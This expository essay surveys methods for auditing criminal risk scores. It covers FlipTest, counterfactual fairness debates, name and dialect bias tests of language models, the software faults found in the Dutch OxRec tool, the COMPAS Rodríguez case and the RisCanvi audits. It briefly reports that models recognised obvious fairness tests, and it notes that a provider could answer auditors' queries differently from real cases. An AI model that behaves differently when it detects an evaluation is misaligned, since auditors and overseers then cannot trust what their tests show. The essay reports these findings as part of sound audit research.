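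The definition is also demanding. Race may affect where people live, what they earn and how often police arrest them, so a risk assessment tool that met the definition would have little left to use besides age. Path-specific versions relax this by allowing race to affect the score through some routes but not others. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that these versions assume the causal graph is already known.

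### Matching people across groups

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids the need for a causal model by matching people. It pairs each member of one group with a counterpart in the other, using optimal transport to make the total distance between paired people as small as possible. The auditor then submits both members of each pair to the tool. The people whose counterpart gets a different result make up the flipset.

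With only one input, the method pairs people by rank. In the earlier example with 0, 1 and 2 arrests in one group and 2, 3 and 7 in the other, it pairs 0 with 2, 1 with 3 and 2 with 7. If the tool flags anyone with three or more arrests, it flags the people with 3 and 7 arrests but not their counterparts, so those two people are in the flipset.

With many inputs, an exact matching can change a lot from one sample to another, so the researchers train two neural networks to approximate it. One turns a member of the first group into a counterpart, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and the other checks whether the counterparts look like real members of the second group. The approximation introduces some errors. When the researchers matched two samples of 10,000 drawn from the same population, 315 people still got a different result from their counterpart.

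"FlipTest: Fairness Testing via Optimal Transport" tests its method on data from the Chicago police, but not on the police's own risk score. The model it tests was trained on that data and deliberately biased, so that it used only age and the number of drug arrests, which were correlated with race. Race was not an input. Of the 3,683 Black people whom this model rated high risk, 1,290 had a white counterpart whom it rated low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people rated low risk, only 4 had a high-risk counterpart. The method also takes the people whose rating differed from their counterpart's and ranks the inputs by how much they differ between the two groups. Drug arrests ranked first.

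Counting flips in each direction can also reveal differences in treatment that group averages hide. If a tool flags the same share of each group, an exact matching gives equal numbers of flips in both directions, but both numbers may be large. In an artificial hiring dataset, a model designed to hire men and women at equal rates favoured women with long hair over their male counterparts, but rejected women with shorter hair while hiring their male counterparts.

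The matching can mislead when the groups differ greatly. In another test on the Chicago data, the researchers compared only people whose police score was in the highest tenth. The 629 white people among them were all quite young, while the 5,335 Black people varied more in age. The method therefore matched some older Black people with younger white people. This age difference apparently caused 102 flips in the unexpected direction.

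A flip is also not a causal counterfactual. In the arrests example, the method would pair a group B member who has 4 arrests with a group A member who has 3, whether policing or age caused the difference. Black and colleagues accept this and treat the flipset as a starting point for investigation. An auditor who has only records could match real people exactly and compare their existing scores. In the Broward County data, however, matched people could still differ in their answers about work and drugs, which the auditor cannot see.

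### The objection that race cannot be switched

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the causal question itself is a mistake, however good the evidence. The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to see how people treat him. Such a test compares two people who are supposed to be identical except for race, so it assumes that race can change while the person otherwise stays the same.

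Kohler-Hausmann rejects that assumption because she regards race as socially constructed. In her view, slavery, segregation and other institutions created the racial categories, and skin colour or a name is only a sign of belonging to one. Changing only the sign therefore doesn't change race, and changing race itself would also change how other facts about the person come about and what they mean, so the two people compared would no longer be otherwise identical. She concludes that a measured effect of race can't establish discrimination without an account of what the racial category is and a moral theory of fair treatment.

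*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs the argument at causal models. These models assume modularity, which means that any one cause-and-effect link can be changed while the others stay intact. The paper's main example is religion. A causal diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing in the resurrection. If every Catholic went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, modularity would imply that being Catholic still meant the same thing and had all its other effects. But attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what makes someone Catholic, so they are not separate effects of being Catholic.

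Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, a standard example. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of some subjects with men is part of what sex means socially, so nobody can change one and hold the other fixed.

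This argument is an objection to the second step of the arrests example, which sets the group to A and leaves the other equations alone. If heavy policing is part of what it means to belong to group B, the extra arrest is not a separate effect of membership. In that case, the model describes a person whose group has changed but whose exposure to the policing that distinguished it has not.

The objection is much weaker against the perturbation test of a formula, because software that stores race and arrests as separate numbers lets an auditor change one without changing the other. But it casts doubt on the claim that a particular defendant would have scored 1.5 had he belonged to another group.

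### Changing the signal instead of the person

Defenders of counterfactual tests reply that experiments need not change anyone's race. In a well-known American experiment, researchers sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names and counted the replies. The statisticians Greiner and Rubin argue that such studies change the employer's perception of race. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which a researcher can change.

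Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that neither defence fully explains the résumé experiment. An employer's perception of an applicant's race can't explain why the applicant has particular qualifications, so it can't replace race throughout a causal model. The name matters because employers infer race from it, not because it is part of race. The researchers dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome because people did not reliably recognise them as Black.

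Weinberger therefore describes the experiment as changing a signal. The researcher changes the name to one the applicant would plausibly have had as a member of the other group, keeps the qualifications the same, and checks whether the employer responds differently. He compares this to an art dealer who cannot turn a forgery into an original but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test is informative because the label normally indicates whether a work is authentic, even though authenticity is valuable only by social convention.

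Weinberger uses the same reasoning to answer Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society where ordinary people must step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. She argues that a test of how people react to capes would miss the social hierarchy that gives the capes their meaning. He agrees that the test wouldn't explain the hierarchy, but says that giving a commoner a cape is a good test of whether people treat Royals differently on the pavement.

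*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) questions whether a researcher can change perceived race alone. A prosecutor who sees a file as belonging to a Black suspect may also form different beliefs about the suspect's income or criminal record. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, a study that holds them fixed removes part of the effect it was meant to measure. If they are separate, the researcher has to show that. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that researchers must state and defend such assumptions, not that tests of discrimination are impossible.

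The disagreement matters little for a formula with thirteen numerical inputs, where the weight on arrests doesn't depend on the defendant's name unless the formula includes that interaction. It matters more for a system that scores whole documents, because a name at the top could change how the rest of the file affects the score.

### Scores produced from text

A language model can estimate risk from a presentence report or a probation officer's notes, which may have no race field. The auditor can still submit matched files that differ only in a signal of race, such as a name or a dialect. Deleting names does not remove every such signal. Research cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that nine models still detected demographic identity from the prose of anonymised résumés.

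In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how dialect affects a language model's output. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English, and a second set of tweets in both dialects that weren't matched in meaning. They put each tweet into a short prompt and compared the probabilities that the model gave to different continuations. In hypothetical trials, the only evidence they gave the model was a tweet by the defendant.

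| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These are averages over models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 produced adjectives such as "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when they gave it only the dialect. A model could therefore pass a test that mentions race openly and still fail a test of dialect. However, the trials differ greatly from real court files, and the models are now several generations old.

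For *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested eleven newer models in February 2026. In one invented case, a first-time offender is caught with two grams of marijuana, and the model must recommend diversion, probation or prison. The offender is named James Smith in one version and Jamal Washington in the other. Across the criminal cases, changing the name or another sign of identity altered 3.7 percent of decisions. That is no more than noise, since changing only punctuation or a single synonym altered about 5 percent. But each model was tested on only ten such pairs. By the calculation used for perturbation tests, a model with no changes in ten pairs could still change its decision in up to 26 percent of cases.

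They also built more realistic cases from the charges, ages and prior records in the Broward County data and gave them to one model, GPT-5.2.

| What differed between the two versions | Pairs | Decisions that changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or race | 200 | 7.5% | 4.6–12.0% |
| Source of the risk assessment | 50 | 14.0% | 7.0–26.2% |
| Emphasis on reoffending or rehabilitation | 50 | 16.0% | 8.3–28.5% |

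Basu and Chakraborty take the higher rates as a sign that their invented cases understate real bias. The result for race is weaker evidence of this, because its interval includes the 5 percent they attribute to noise. The rate also doesn't show how many of the fifteen changed decisions were harsher to the Black defendant.

A larger study of other decisions also found little effect of names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The order of the candidates had an effect at least as large as any demographic difference they measured.

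The study also found a weakness in obvious tests, which the models could recognize. When the researchers put four identical applications with different names in one request, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. That figure fell to 2 percent when the researchers spread the names over applications of varying quality. An auditor of a sentencing or parole model should therefore submit matched files in separate requests, hidden among other cases. Planting a known disparity, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, shows how small an effect the audit can detect.

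Neither study tested dialect, so their results don't show that newer models have lost the prejudice Hofmann and colleagues found. A model may also rate people differently in intermediate steps even when its final decisions are even-handed. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated texts containing names associated with Black people as more aggressive. When the same texts were about whether to hire someone, the models tended to favour applicants with minority names. If a probation service used a model to rate aggression in case notes and then entered the ratings into a formula, the aggression bias could affect the scores without showing up in a test of the model's final decisions.

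Comparing final decisions also misses cases where race enters the reasoning without changing the decision. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model twice judged the same defendant high risk but relied on race in only one of its written explanations. Auditors who can see a numerical score or the probability of each answer may detect an influence too small to change the decision.

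Basu and Chakraborty had each model only extract facts, such as the severity of the charge and the prior record, and used a short published rule to make the decision. Across all their subject areas and types of change, this lowered the rate of changed decisions for seven of nine models. For GPT-5.2 it raised the rate from 3.7 to 6.2 percent, probably because the model extracted facts inconsistently. An auditor can read the rule, but still has to use matched files to test the extraction.

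## Finding faults in the calculation and the data

An auditor can work out which facts a score depends on and still not know whether the score is right. Scores go wrong in three ways:

- **Calculation fault:** the software departs from the formula its maker intended.
- **Input error:** the software calculates correctly from a wrong answer.
- **Misapplication:** the software follows the formula, but the agency uses it on people, or with definitions, that the maker did not build it for.

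### Three faults in OxRec's software

The Dutch inspectors who examined OxRec in 2025, and whose report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* came out in February 2026, could read the source code, its version history and the functional design, which describes what the programmers were meant to build. They found three calculation faults, all dating from the tool's introduction in 2018:

1. OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not. The software had swapped them.
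2. The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
3. In the score for general reoffending, drug misuse had a weight of 0.512. The published weight is 0.571.

The swap raised the scores of people who had not been in detention and lowered those of people with long detentions. The software put people with short detentions in the wrong group, but the swap gave that group the formula they should have had, so the two errors cancelled out.

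How far the swap moved a score can be worked out from the formulas that Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) published in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, their test of OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people. All of them have the form

> risk = 1 − S^exp(k × (c + total))

Here the total is the sum of the weights for a person's answers, and *c* is the small constant that replaces migration background. *S* is the share of people with *c* + total = 0 who do not reoffend, and *k* is a factor that shrinks all the Swedish weights to suit Dutch data. For the risk within two years, the values are:

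| Score | Group | S | k | Risk if c + total = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Detained | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | 55.5% |
| General | Not detained | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | 43.9% |
| Violent | Detained | 0.7810 | 0.7644 | 21.9% |
| Violent | Not detained | 0.8166 | 0.6884 | 18.3% |

Someone who had not been in detention and should have had a general risk of 43.9 percent (medium) therefore got 55.5 percent (high). The violent score changed much less. The wrong drug weight had a smaller effect, lowering a risk of 55.5 percent to 53.7 percent.

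### A share of combinations is not a share of people

To estimate the fault's effect, the inspectors generated all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers and scored each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did.

| Risk category | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
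| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The percentages behind the categories were never exactly right. For general reoffending, they were too low in 75 percent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2. Some were off by more than 15 points. For violent reoffending, the average error was about one point.

In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the State Secretary attributed the 21 and 6 percent to faults in the implementation. The figures also include the effect of omitting two inputs, migration background and severe mental illness, which the inspectors' correct version used but the Dutch OxRec leaves out.

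The appendix that explains the simulation describes no weighting by how common each combination is, so a profile that fits thousands of people counts as much as one that fits nobody. Weighting the combinations could reverse the finding that the errors usually made the risk too low. The form has four lengths of detention, and three of them are six months or more, where the swap lowers the score. If the four occur equally often, and people who were never in detention fall under the shortest, then 75 percent of the combinations describe detentions of six months or more. The inspectors found the risk too low in the same share, but they give no breakdown by detention, so the match may be a coincidence.

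Real people are distributed quite differently. The counts below come from the Dutch data that Fazel and colleagues used and exclude 172 prisoners whose length of detention was missing.

| Detention | People | Effect of the swap on general risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,329 | Usually too high |
| Under six months | 6,938 | None |
| Six months or more | 1,962 | Usually too low |

In this population, the swap would have overstated the risk of about three times as many people as it understated. The data are from 2011 and 2012, and the mix may have changed since. The wrong drug weight also lowers scores, but only by a point or two.

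The probation service could recalculate the scores from the answers it has collected since 2018 and count how many people's categories the faults changed. Van Bruggen told parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults led to different advice, because the advice rested on human judgement. That is a reason not to expect an answer about the advice, but the scores can still be corrected. In 2023 and 2024 the officers' final judgement agreed with OxRec in 78 percent of cases, although some officers would have reached the same judgement without it.

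The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. It intends to start again once it has made all the improvements, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026).

### Exposing a wrong weight with two queries

An outsider with query access and the published formula could have found the swap and the wrong weight without seeing any code. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a sum:

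> ln(−ln(1 − risk)) = ln(−ln S) + k × (c + total)

If the auditor submits two cases that differ in one answer, everything else cancels, and what remains is the weight of that answer:

> weight = [ln(−ln(1 − risk₂)) − ln(−ln(1 − risk₁))] / k

Suppose the software used the right *S* and *k* for someone with a short detention, and gave a general risk of 40.0 percent without drug misuse. With drug misuse, the faulty software gives 54.8 percent. The transformed values are −0.672 and −0.231, and their difference divided by 0.8604 is 0.513. This matches 0.512 within rounding error and is clearly not 0.571. The correct software would have given 56.6 percent with drug misuse.

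The test works even if the screen shows only whole percentages, as in the inspectors' example of OxRec's output. A change from 40 to 55 percent could come from any weight from 0.48 to 0.55, a range that still excludes the published weight.

The same test on someone who had not been in detention would almost certainly have missed the fault. For these people the software wrongly used the *k* for detained people, so drug misuse added

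> 0.8604 × 0.512 = 0.4405

where the published formula gives

> 0.7741 × 0.571 = 0.4420

The two errors nearly cancel, so the resulting percentages differ by less than a tenth of a point. But all the other weights would have looked 11 percent too large, because 0.8604 is 11 percent more than 0.7741. An auditor who noticed that only the drug misuse weight fitted would have had reason to suspect two faults.

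The swap is easier to find. The auditor enters the same answers for someone who was not in detention and for someone detained for under six months. If *c* + total is zero in both cases, the published formula gives a risk of 43.9 percent for the first person and 55.5 percent for the second. The faulty software treated these two people alike and would have given both 55.5 percent.

Checking every weight takes few queries. If age and the neighbourhood score are counted once each, OxRec's form has 19 possible changes from a starting case, so 20 cases are enough for people who have been in detention. The formula for everyone else needs 17 because it has no term for the length of detention. These numbers are enough if the software adds up the weights as published. To find an interaction that isn't in the formula, the auditor would need the broader sampling used in perturbation tests.

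### What the queries would have missed

The misclassification of short detentions changed no scores while the swap was in place. An auditor might have inferred it from the pattern, since the formula was right below six months and wrong above. But if a programmer had repaired only the swap, the misclassification would have started to affect scores. The software would then have applied the wrong formula to the largest group in the Dutch data, and a person who should score 55.5 percent would have scored 43.9. This example supports the inspectors' recommendation to check the software again after every change.

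Queries also test only the current version. The inspectors could date the faults to 2018 because they had the version history.

In practice, outsiders could not submit queries. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, explains that the tool is built into the probation service's computer system. The developers' free online calculator is separate software, so testing it would not have revealed the Dutch faults.

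The advisory report that goes to the defendant, the prosecutor and the judge includes OxRec's results. A defence lawyer who knew how the officer had answered the thirteen questions could also have checked those results by putting the answers into the published formula and comparing the percentages. For a client who had not been in detention, the difference could have been more than ten percentage points. Summary figures showing many high scores among people outside prison might also have raised suspicion, because Fazel and colleagues had noted that very few people in that group had a general risk above 50 percent.

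The register entry would not have helped find the faults. The service last changed it in December 2025, five months after the inspectors shared their first findings, but it still described the weights as scientifically based and mentioned none of the faults.

The inspectors found no wrong calculations in three other tools, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Those tools add up whole points, and staff can see the points for each answer, whereas with OxRec they see only the result. But the software for the three tools left out the combined risk category that the manuals require when staff use more than one tool.

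### The right formula for other people

OxRec would have been misapplied even if the programmers had made no mistakes. Its weights come from data on Swedish prisoners, but the Dutch service also uses it for suspects who have not yet been convicted. Even the people outside prison in the Dutch test data had at least one previous conviction.

The definitions of eleven of the thirteen inputs also changed. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while in the Netherlands volunteering and looking after one's children also count. For alcohol misuse, Fazel and colleagues had to replace a diagnosis with a note that the person drank a lot. A weight that fits people with a diagnosed disorder may be too large for people who merely drink a lot, even if the software applies it correctly.

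Comparison with the published formula can't reveal this, because the formula itself is in doubt. The auditor needs to know who reoffended. Fazel and colleagues found that 44 percent of the Dutch prisoners had reoffended within two years, compared with 59 percent of the Swedish ones, and that the original formula predicted far too many offences. They adjusted *S* and *k* until the predicted totals matched, but left the individual weights alone because they considered new ones unnecessary. The inspectors disagreed, and pointed out that the tool also ranked people less well than in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.75.

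Both sides have a point, because totals can match while the scores of particular people are wrong. For example, the Dutch data did not record severe mental illness, so the researchers assumed that nobody had it. This has little effect on an average, since only 3 percent of the Swedish prisoners had such an illness. But the probation service kept the assumption when scoring individuals. Someone with a psychosis therefore gets the same score as an otherwise identical person without one, and that score understates their risk of violent reoffending. An outsider can discover this without querying the model, because the form has no question about severe mental illness.

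### A wrong answer in New York

In July 2016 a parole board in New York State turned down Glenn Rodríguez, citing a COMPAS score that rated him high risk. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reported that he had a job and a place to live waiting for him and had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction.

Rodríguez traced the score to question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the prisoner seems to have "notable disciplinary issues". COMPAS in New York already takes the official disciplinary record as a separate input, so this question adds the evaluator's opinion. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, quoted on the sociology website The Society Pages, Rodríguez had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds, who let him see their results. One had the same answers except on question 19. For another, the evaluator's answer to that question changed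 from yes to no at a reassessment, and his score fell from 8 to 1.

This is the two-query test, carried out with real prisoners. It is good evidence that question 19 can greatly affect the score, but it doesn't establish what Rodríguez himself would have scored, because the other man was older at his reassessment and something else about him may also have changed. A drop of seven deciles is surprisingly large for one answer out of about two dozen.

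If Rodríguez had known the weight, he could have subtracted it from his raw score and looked up the new decile. He might have been able to work out the weight from the other man's two raw scores, because in a formula that adds up the answers, the same change moves everyone's raw score by the same amount. But he had only deciles, which do not allow this calculation.

He returned to the parole board in 2017 with the same score. According to Wexler's *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), without the weights he could not explain how the error had affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it, so he had to argue for parole despite the score. He succeeded and left prison that May. Law & Crime reports that the answer was eventually admitted to be incorrect, but the board had only the uncorrected score when it made its decision.

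The court in *Loomis* was reassured that a defendant can check the answers for mistakes. Rodríguez found a mistake but did not get it corrected. Testing the software would not have helped either, since the program may have processed the answer it received correctly. An auditor who wants to know how common such errors are has to go back to the files. The auditor can, for example, have a second evaluator complete the questionnaire for a random sample of people, without seeing the original answers, and then score both versions. On a question like number 19, the two evaluators may disagree even if neither has made a factual mistake.

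### Long records and low scores

Auditors who cannot see the files sometimes look for scores that seem implausible. Rudin and colleagues found that many people in the Broward County data had long criminal histories but low COMPAS scores. A clerk may have failed to enter some of their arrests, or the software may have miscalculated. In documented cases, people received wrong COMPAS scores because their criminal history data was wrong, and they had no way to correct the error after the decision.

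But the low scores may have innocent explanations. On the age curve that Rudin and colleagues reconstructed, a 60-year-old's general raw score starts 1.5 points below a 20-year-old's, which could offset a good deal of criminal history. The person may have given favourable answers about work and drugs that no outsider has seen. COMPAS may also give criminal history less weight than people expect, or the county's public records may be wrong while the questionnaire is right. Rudin and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations applied, or whether the low scores were errors at all.

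A public formula lets someone who has the answers recalculate the score and trace a wrong result to either the answers or the software, but it doesn't prevent typing mistakes. Rudin and colleagues mention a case involving a transparent tool, in which an error contributed to the release of a dangerous person who committed a murder while on bail.

That comparison fails with COMPAS because there is no agreed formula to compare the software with. equivant does not stand by the equation in the practitioners' guide, and Rudin and colleagues asked whether practitioners and reporters might also make the "error" of taking it literally. A weight of 0.512 in OxRec is a fault because the developers published 0.571, whereas a curve in COMPAS where the guide has a straight line could be a fault in the software, a mistake in the guide or a deliberate feature that the company never described.

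Query access alone would not solve this. An auditor could check that the same answers always give the same score, that the score falls as age increases, and that it does not fall as arrests increase. A weight with the right sign but the wrong size would pass all three checks.

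## What outside testing cannot settle and what more access adds

An auditor with unlimited queries can learn what score a tool gives any case they submit. But two tools can compute the same scores in different ways, and the scores don't show how the maker chose the weights.

### What the answers leave open

Suppose two companies sell risk assessment tools with the same formula:

> score = 0.3 × prior arrests + 0.5 × no job

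The first company fitted the weights to records that contained nothing about race. The second company fitted many models, found several that were about equally accurate, and picked the one that gave one racial group the highest scores. By coincidence, both ended up with the same weights. If f₁ and f₂ are the two tools, then

> f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every possible case x

Every query therefore gets the same answer from both, so an auditor who sees only the answers has to reach the same conclusion about both.

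The difference could decide an equal protection lawsuit in the United States, because such a claim requires a discriminatory purpose, and only the second company had one. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that intent matters in much of American law, and that an auditor can't learn the developers' reasoning from the finished model alone.

Queries also leave cases untested, unless the tool has few enough input combinations for the auditor to try them all. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The sampling bounds for perturbation tests limit how common an undetected rule can be, but they can't rule one out.

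Knowing one more fact about a model's form can save the auditor a huge number of queries. If the auditor knows that OxRec adds up fixed weights, 20 well-chosen cases are enough to determine the score of everyone who has been in detention. Without that knowledge, the auditor would have to try every combination of answers to be certain. Cen and Alur call the form of a model without its weights the model skeleton.

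An audit also describes only the version that the auditor tested. Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only while the agency runs the same version with the same settings. An auditor with access to the program file can record its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. The agency can later recompute the hash and compare the two. An auditor with only query access can resubmit old test cases, but will miss any change that doesn't affect their scores.

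A provider that can recognise an auditor's queries can also answer them differently from real cases.

### What each further kind of access settles

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What the maker says the tool does, and for whom | Whether the software does it |
| Training data | Whose records the weights come from, and whether they include race | Which of many possible models the maker chose |
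| Development records | Why the maker chose these inputs, weights and cut-offs | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Source code and weights | How the tool scores every case, including untested ones | Whether the agency runs this code, and whether the weights suit the people it scores |

An auditor can learn little about a tool's behaviour from its training data alone because, as Cen and Alur explain, the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. If the maker also discloses the fitting procedure, the auditor can fit the model once with race and once without it, then compare both sets of weights with the tool's own to test whether the maker used race while building it. In the earlier example about migration background, a weight of 0.30 for low income instead of 0.38 would show that the maker had used migration background.

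Refitting would not expose the second company in the example above, because its weights match those of a company that never looked at race. The evidence is in the second company's development records, such as a list of the models it rejected and why.

These records also show who made the policy choices. RisCanvi is the risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led its design team, told Euronews that those in charge can change its points system to release more or fewer people (Anna Desmarais, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*, 2024). An auditor who locates a cut-off by querying the tool still can't tell from the queries who moved it or why.

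### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need two kinds of access beyond queries. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and run the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor the code, documentation, training data and results of the maker's own tests. They also report that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

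Much of their evidence concerns neural networks. For example, an auditor who can see inside a network can calculate which small changes to an input will affect the output most, and so find failures that a blind search would miss. That calculation adds little for a formula with thirteen inputs, because the auditor can read the weights.

Their point about components does apply to simple tools. An auditor with only query access sees the combined effect of all the parts and can't study each one separately. OxRec's two errors cancelled out in the scores of people with short detentions, so they could stay hidden there until the inspectors read the code.

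Cen and Alur treat query access as the minimum for an audit. Unlike training data or documentation, it provides evidence about the model that will actually score people. The auditor can try situations that haven't arisen yet and reuse the same test after the maker redesigns the model. Cen and Alur accept that queries aren't always enough, but they consider access to the whole development process often unnecessary, partly because an audit method meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

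They also say that query access protects trade secrets because the auditor sees only outputs, but this is doubtful for a simple formula. If the 20 OxRec queries returned exact percentages, they would reveal the weights. A vendor that wants to keep a similar formula secret therefore has a reason to refuse queries too, or to return only risk bands.

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much access it needs. Someone first chooses a presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it must produce the evidence. Suppose 100 random probes show no effect of race. If the legal presumption is that the tool doesn't use race, that presumption stands. If the presumption is that race affects at least 1 percent of cases, the vendor has to disprove it, and 100 clean probes are not enough. The vendor would need about 300 by the sampling bounds for perturbation tests, or could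 show the auditor the formula and avoid sampling. A presumption against the vendor therefore gives it a reason to offer more access.

A law can also require an audit but specify the wrong kind of evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. As Cen and Alur describe the rules, the auditor must compare selection or scoring rates by sex and race, using historical data. The auditor may use invented cases only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. This audit measures only disparities between groups, so it could miss a tool's direct use of race.

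Both papers treat queries as useful but sometimes insufficient, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on what access an auditor should get by default. For a risk assessment tool with a few dozen weights, the case for full access is strong because reading the formula takes less work than running a large set of queries and covers every case.

### Two audits of RisCanvi

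Two organisations with very different access audited RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool for prisoners, at about the same time, so their audits show how access affects what an audit can find. The tool covers five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of a sentence, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Staff first screen a prisoner on 10 factors. If the result is high for any of the five risks, they carry out a full assessment of 43 factors, which gives a low, medium or high rating. Some prisoners, such as those convicted of certain violent offences, go straight to the full assessment. Judges deciding on parole see the results.

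The auditing company Eticas carried out what it calls an adversarial audit of RisCanvi, without the tool's internal data. It interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists, and analysed public data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. According to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, RisCanvi doesn't meet the required standards of reliability and fairness, and prisoners often don't know about the system or their own risk rating. Eticas also found correlations between the risk factors that it considers arbitrary.

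The interviews are good evidence of what prisoners and staff understand, which querying the tool could not reveal. The statistical findings are harder to interpret. Eticas reports that staff change RisCanvi's result in fewer than 5 percent of cases and takes this as a sign that humans have too little influence, but staff may leave a result alone because they agree with it. Andrés Pueyo objected that the tool had changed substantially since 2015. An auditor with the current formula and the old answers could have responded by rescoring the same people, but Eticas described the calculation as opaque.

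Dribia Data Research, a data company, had much more to work with. Its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) lists what an audit of RisCanvi requires: the documentation, the tool's inputs and outputs, records of what the prisoners went on to do, and the code. The Catalan prison administration supplied assessments and records of incidents in prison. Dribia also used an extended version of a public file on 3,562 people released in 2015, apparently the data Eticas had used. The extended version included identifiers that linked these people to the prison records.

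Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full assessment. Errors were more common for people under 30 on three of the five risks, but the disparity was below Dribia's accepted ratio of 1.2. The screening did worse, more often missing the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30, and making more errors about reoffending by foreigners. These differences in error rates don't show whether RisCanvi uses nationality or a proxy for it.

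The full assessment also missed most people who reoffended, rating only 19 percent of them high risk, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't reoffend. The screening flagged none of the people who later broke the terms of their sentence as at risk of doing so.

Access to the software revealed a problem that neither public records nor queries could have shown. The code had no documentation, and Dribia concluded that answering questions about it or changing it depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. If only one person understands a program, an auditor with the source code may still need that person's help to read it.

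| Audit | Access | A finding that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Eticas on RisCanvi | Interviews and public records | Prisoners often don't know their own risk rating |
| Dribia on RisCanvi | Internal records, documentation and software | One outside consultant controls undocumented code |
| Dutch inspectorate on OxRec | Source code, version history and functional design | The software had departed from the published formula since 2018 |

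The two verdicts on RisCanvi are partly about different things, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. A tool can have similar error rates across groups and still be impossible for a prisoner to challenge. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret such results. Dribia, unlike Eticas, needed the cooperation of the administration whose tool it was auditing. A public inspectorate with its own legal powers can have wide access without depending on that cooperation.

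### Publishing the formula, showing it to experts, or proving a property

Vendors have several reasons for secrecy besides protecting their investment from competitors. Anyone who sees the code or data might leak them, and training records contain private information about real people. People might also game a known formula, for example by claiming to have a stable address if they knew that having one lowers the score. Gaming is a reasonable concern for interview answers that nobody checks, but much less so for convictions, which court records can confirm. American courts use the PSA even though its scoring rules are public.

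#### Simple published tools

Rudin and colleagues would replace secret tools with simple published ones. Their strongest argument is that judges have to combine the score with facts the tool doesn't use. A judge who can't see how much age and past arrests raised a defendant's score has no basis for deciding how far a new drug treatment programme should lower it. The judge must then either ignore the score or let it largely decide the case.

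Rudin and colleagues give an example of a readable model, a rule that a computer derived from data. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend using this rule, but anyone can see that it treats men and women differently and object to that.

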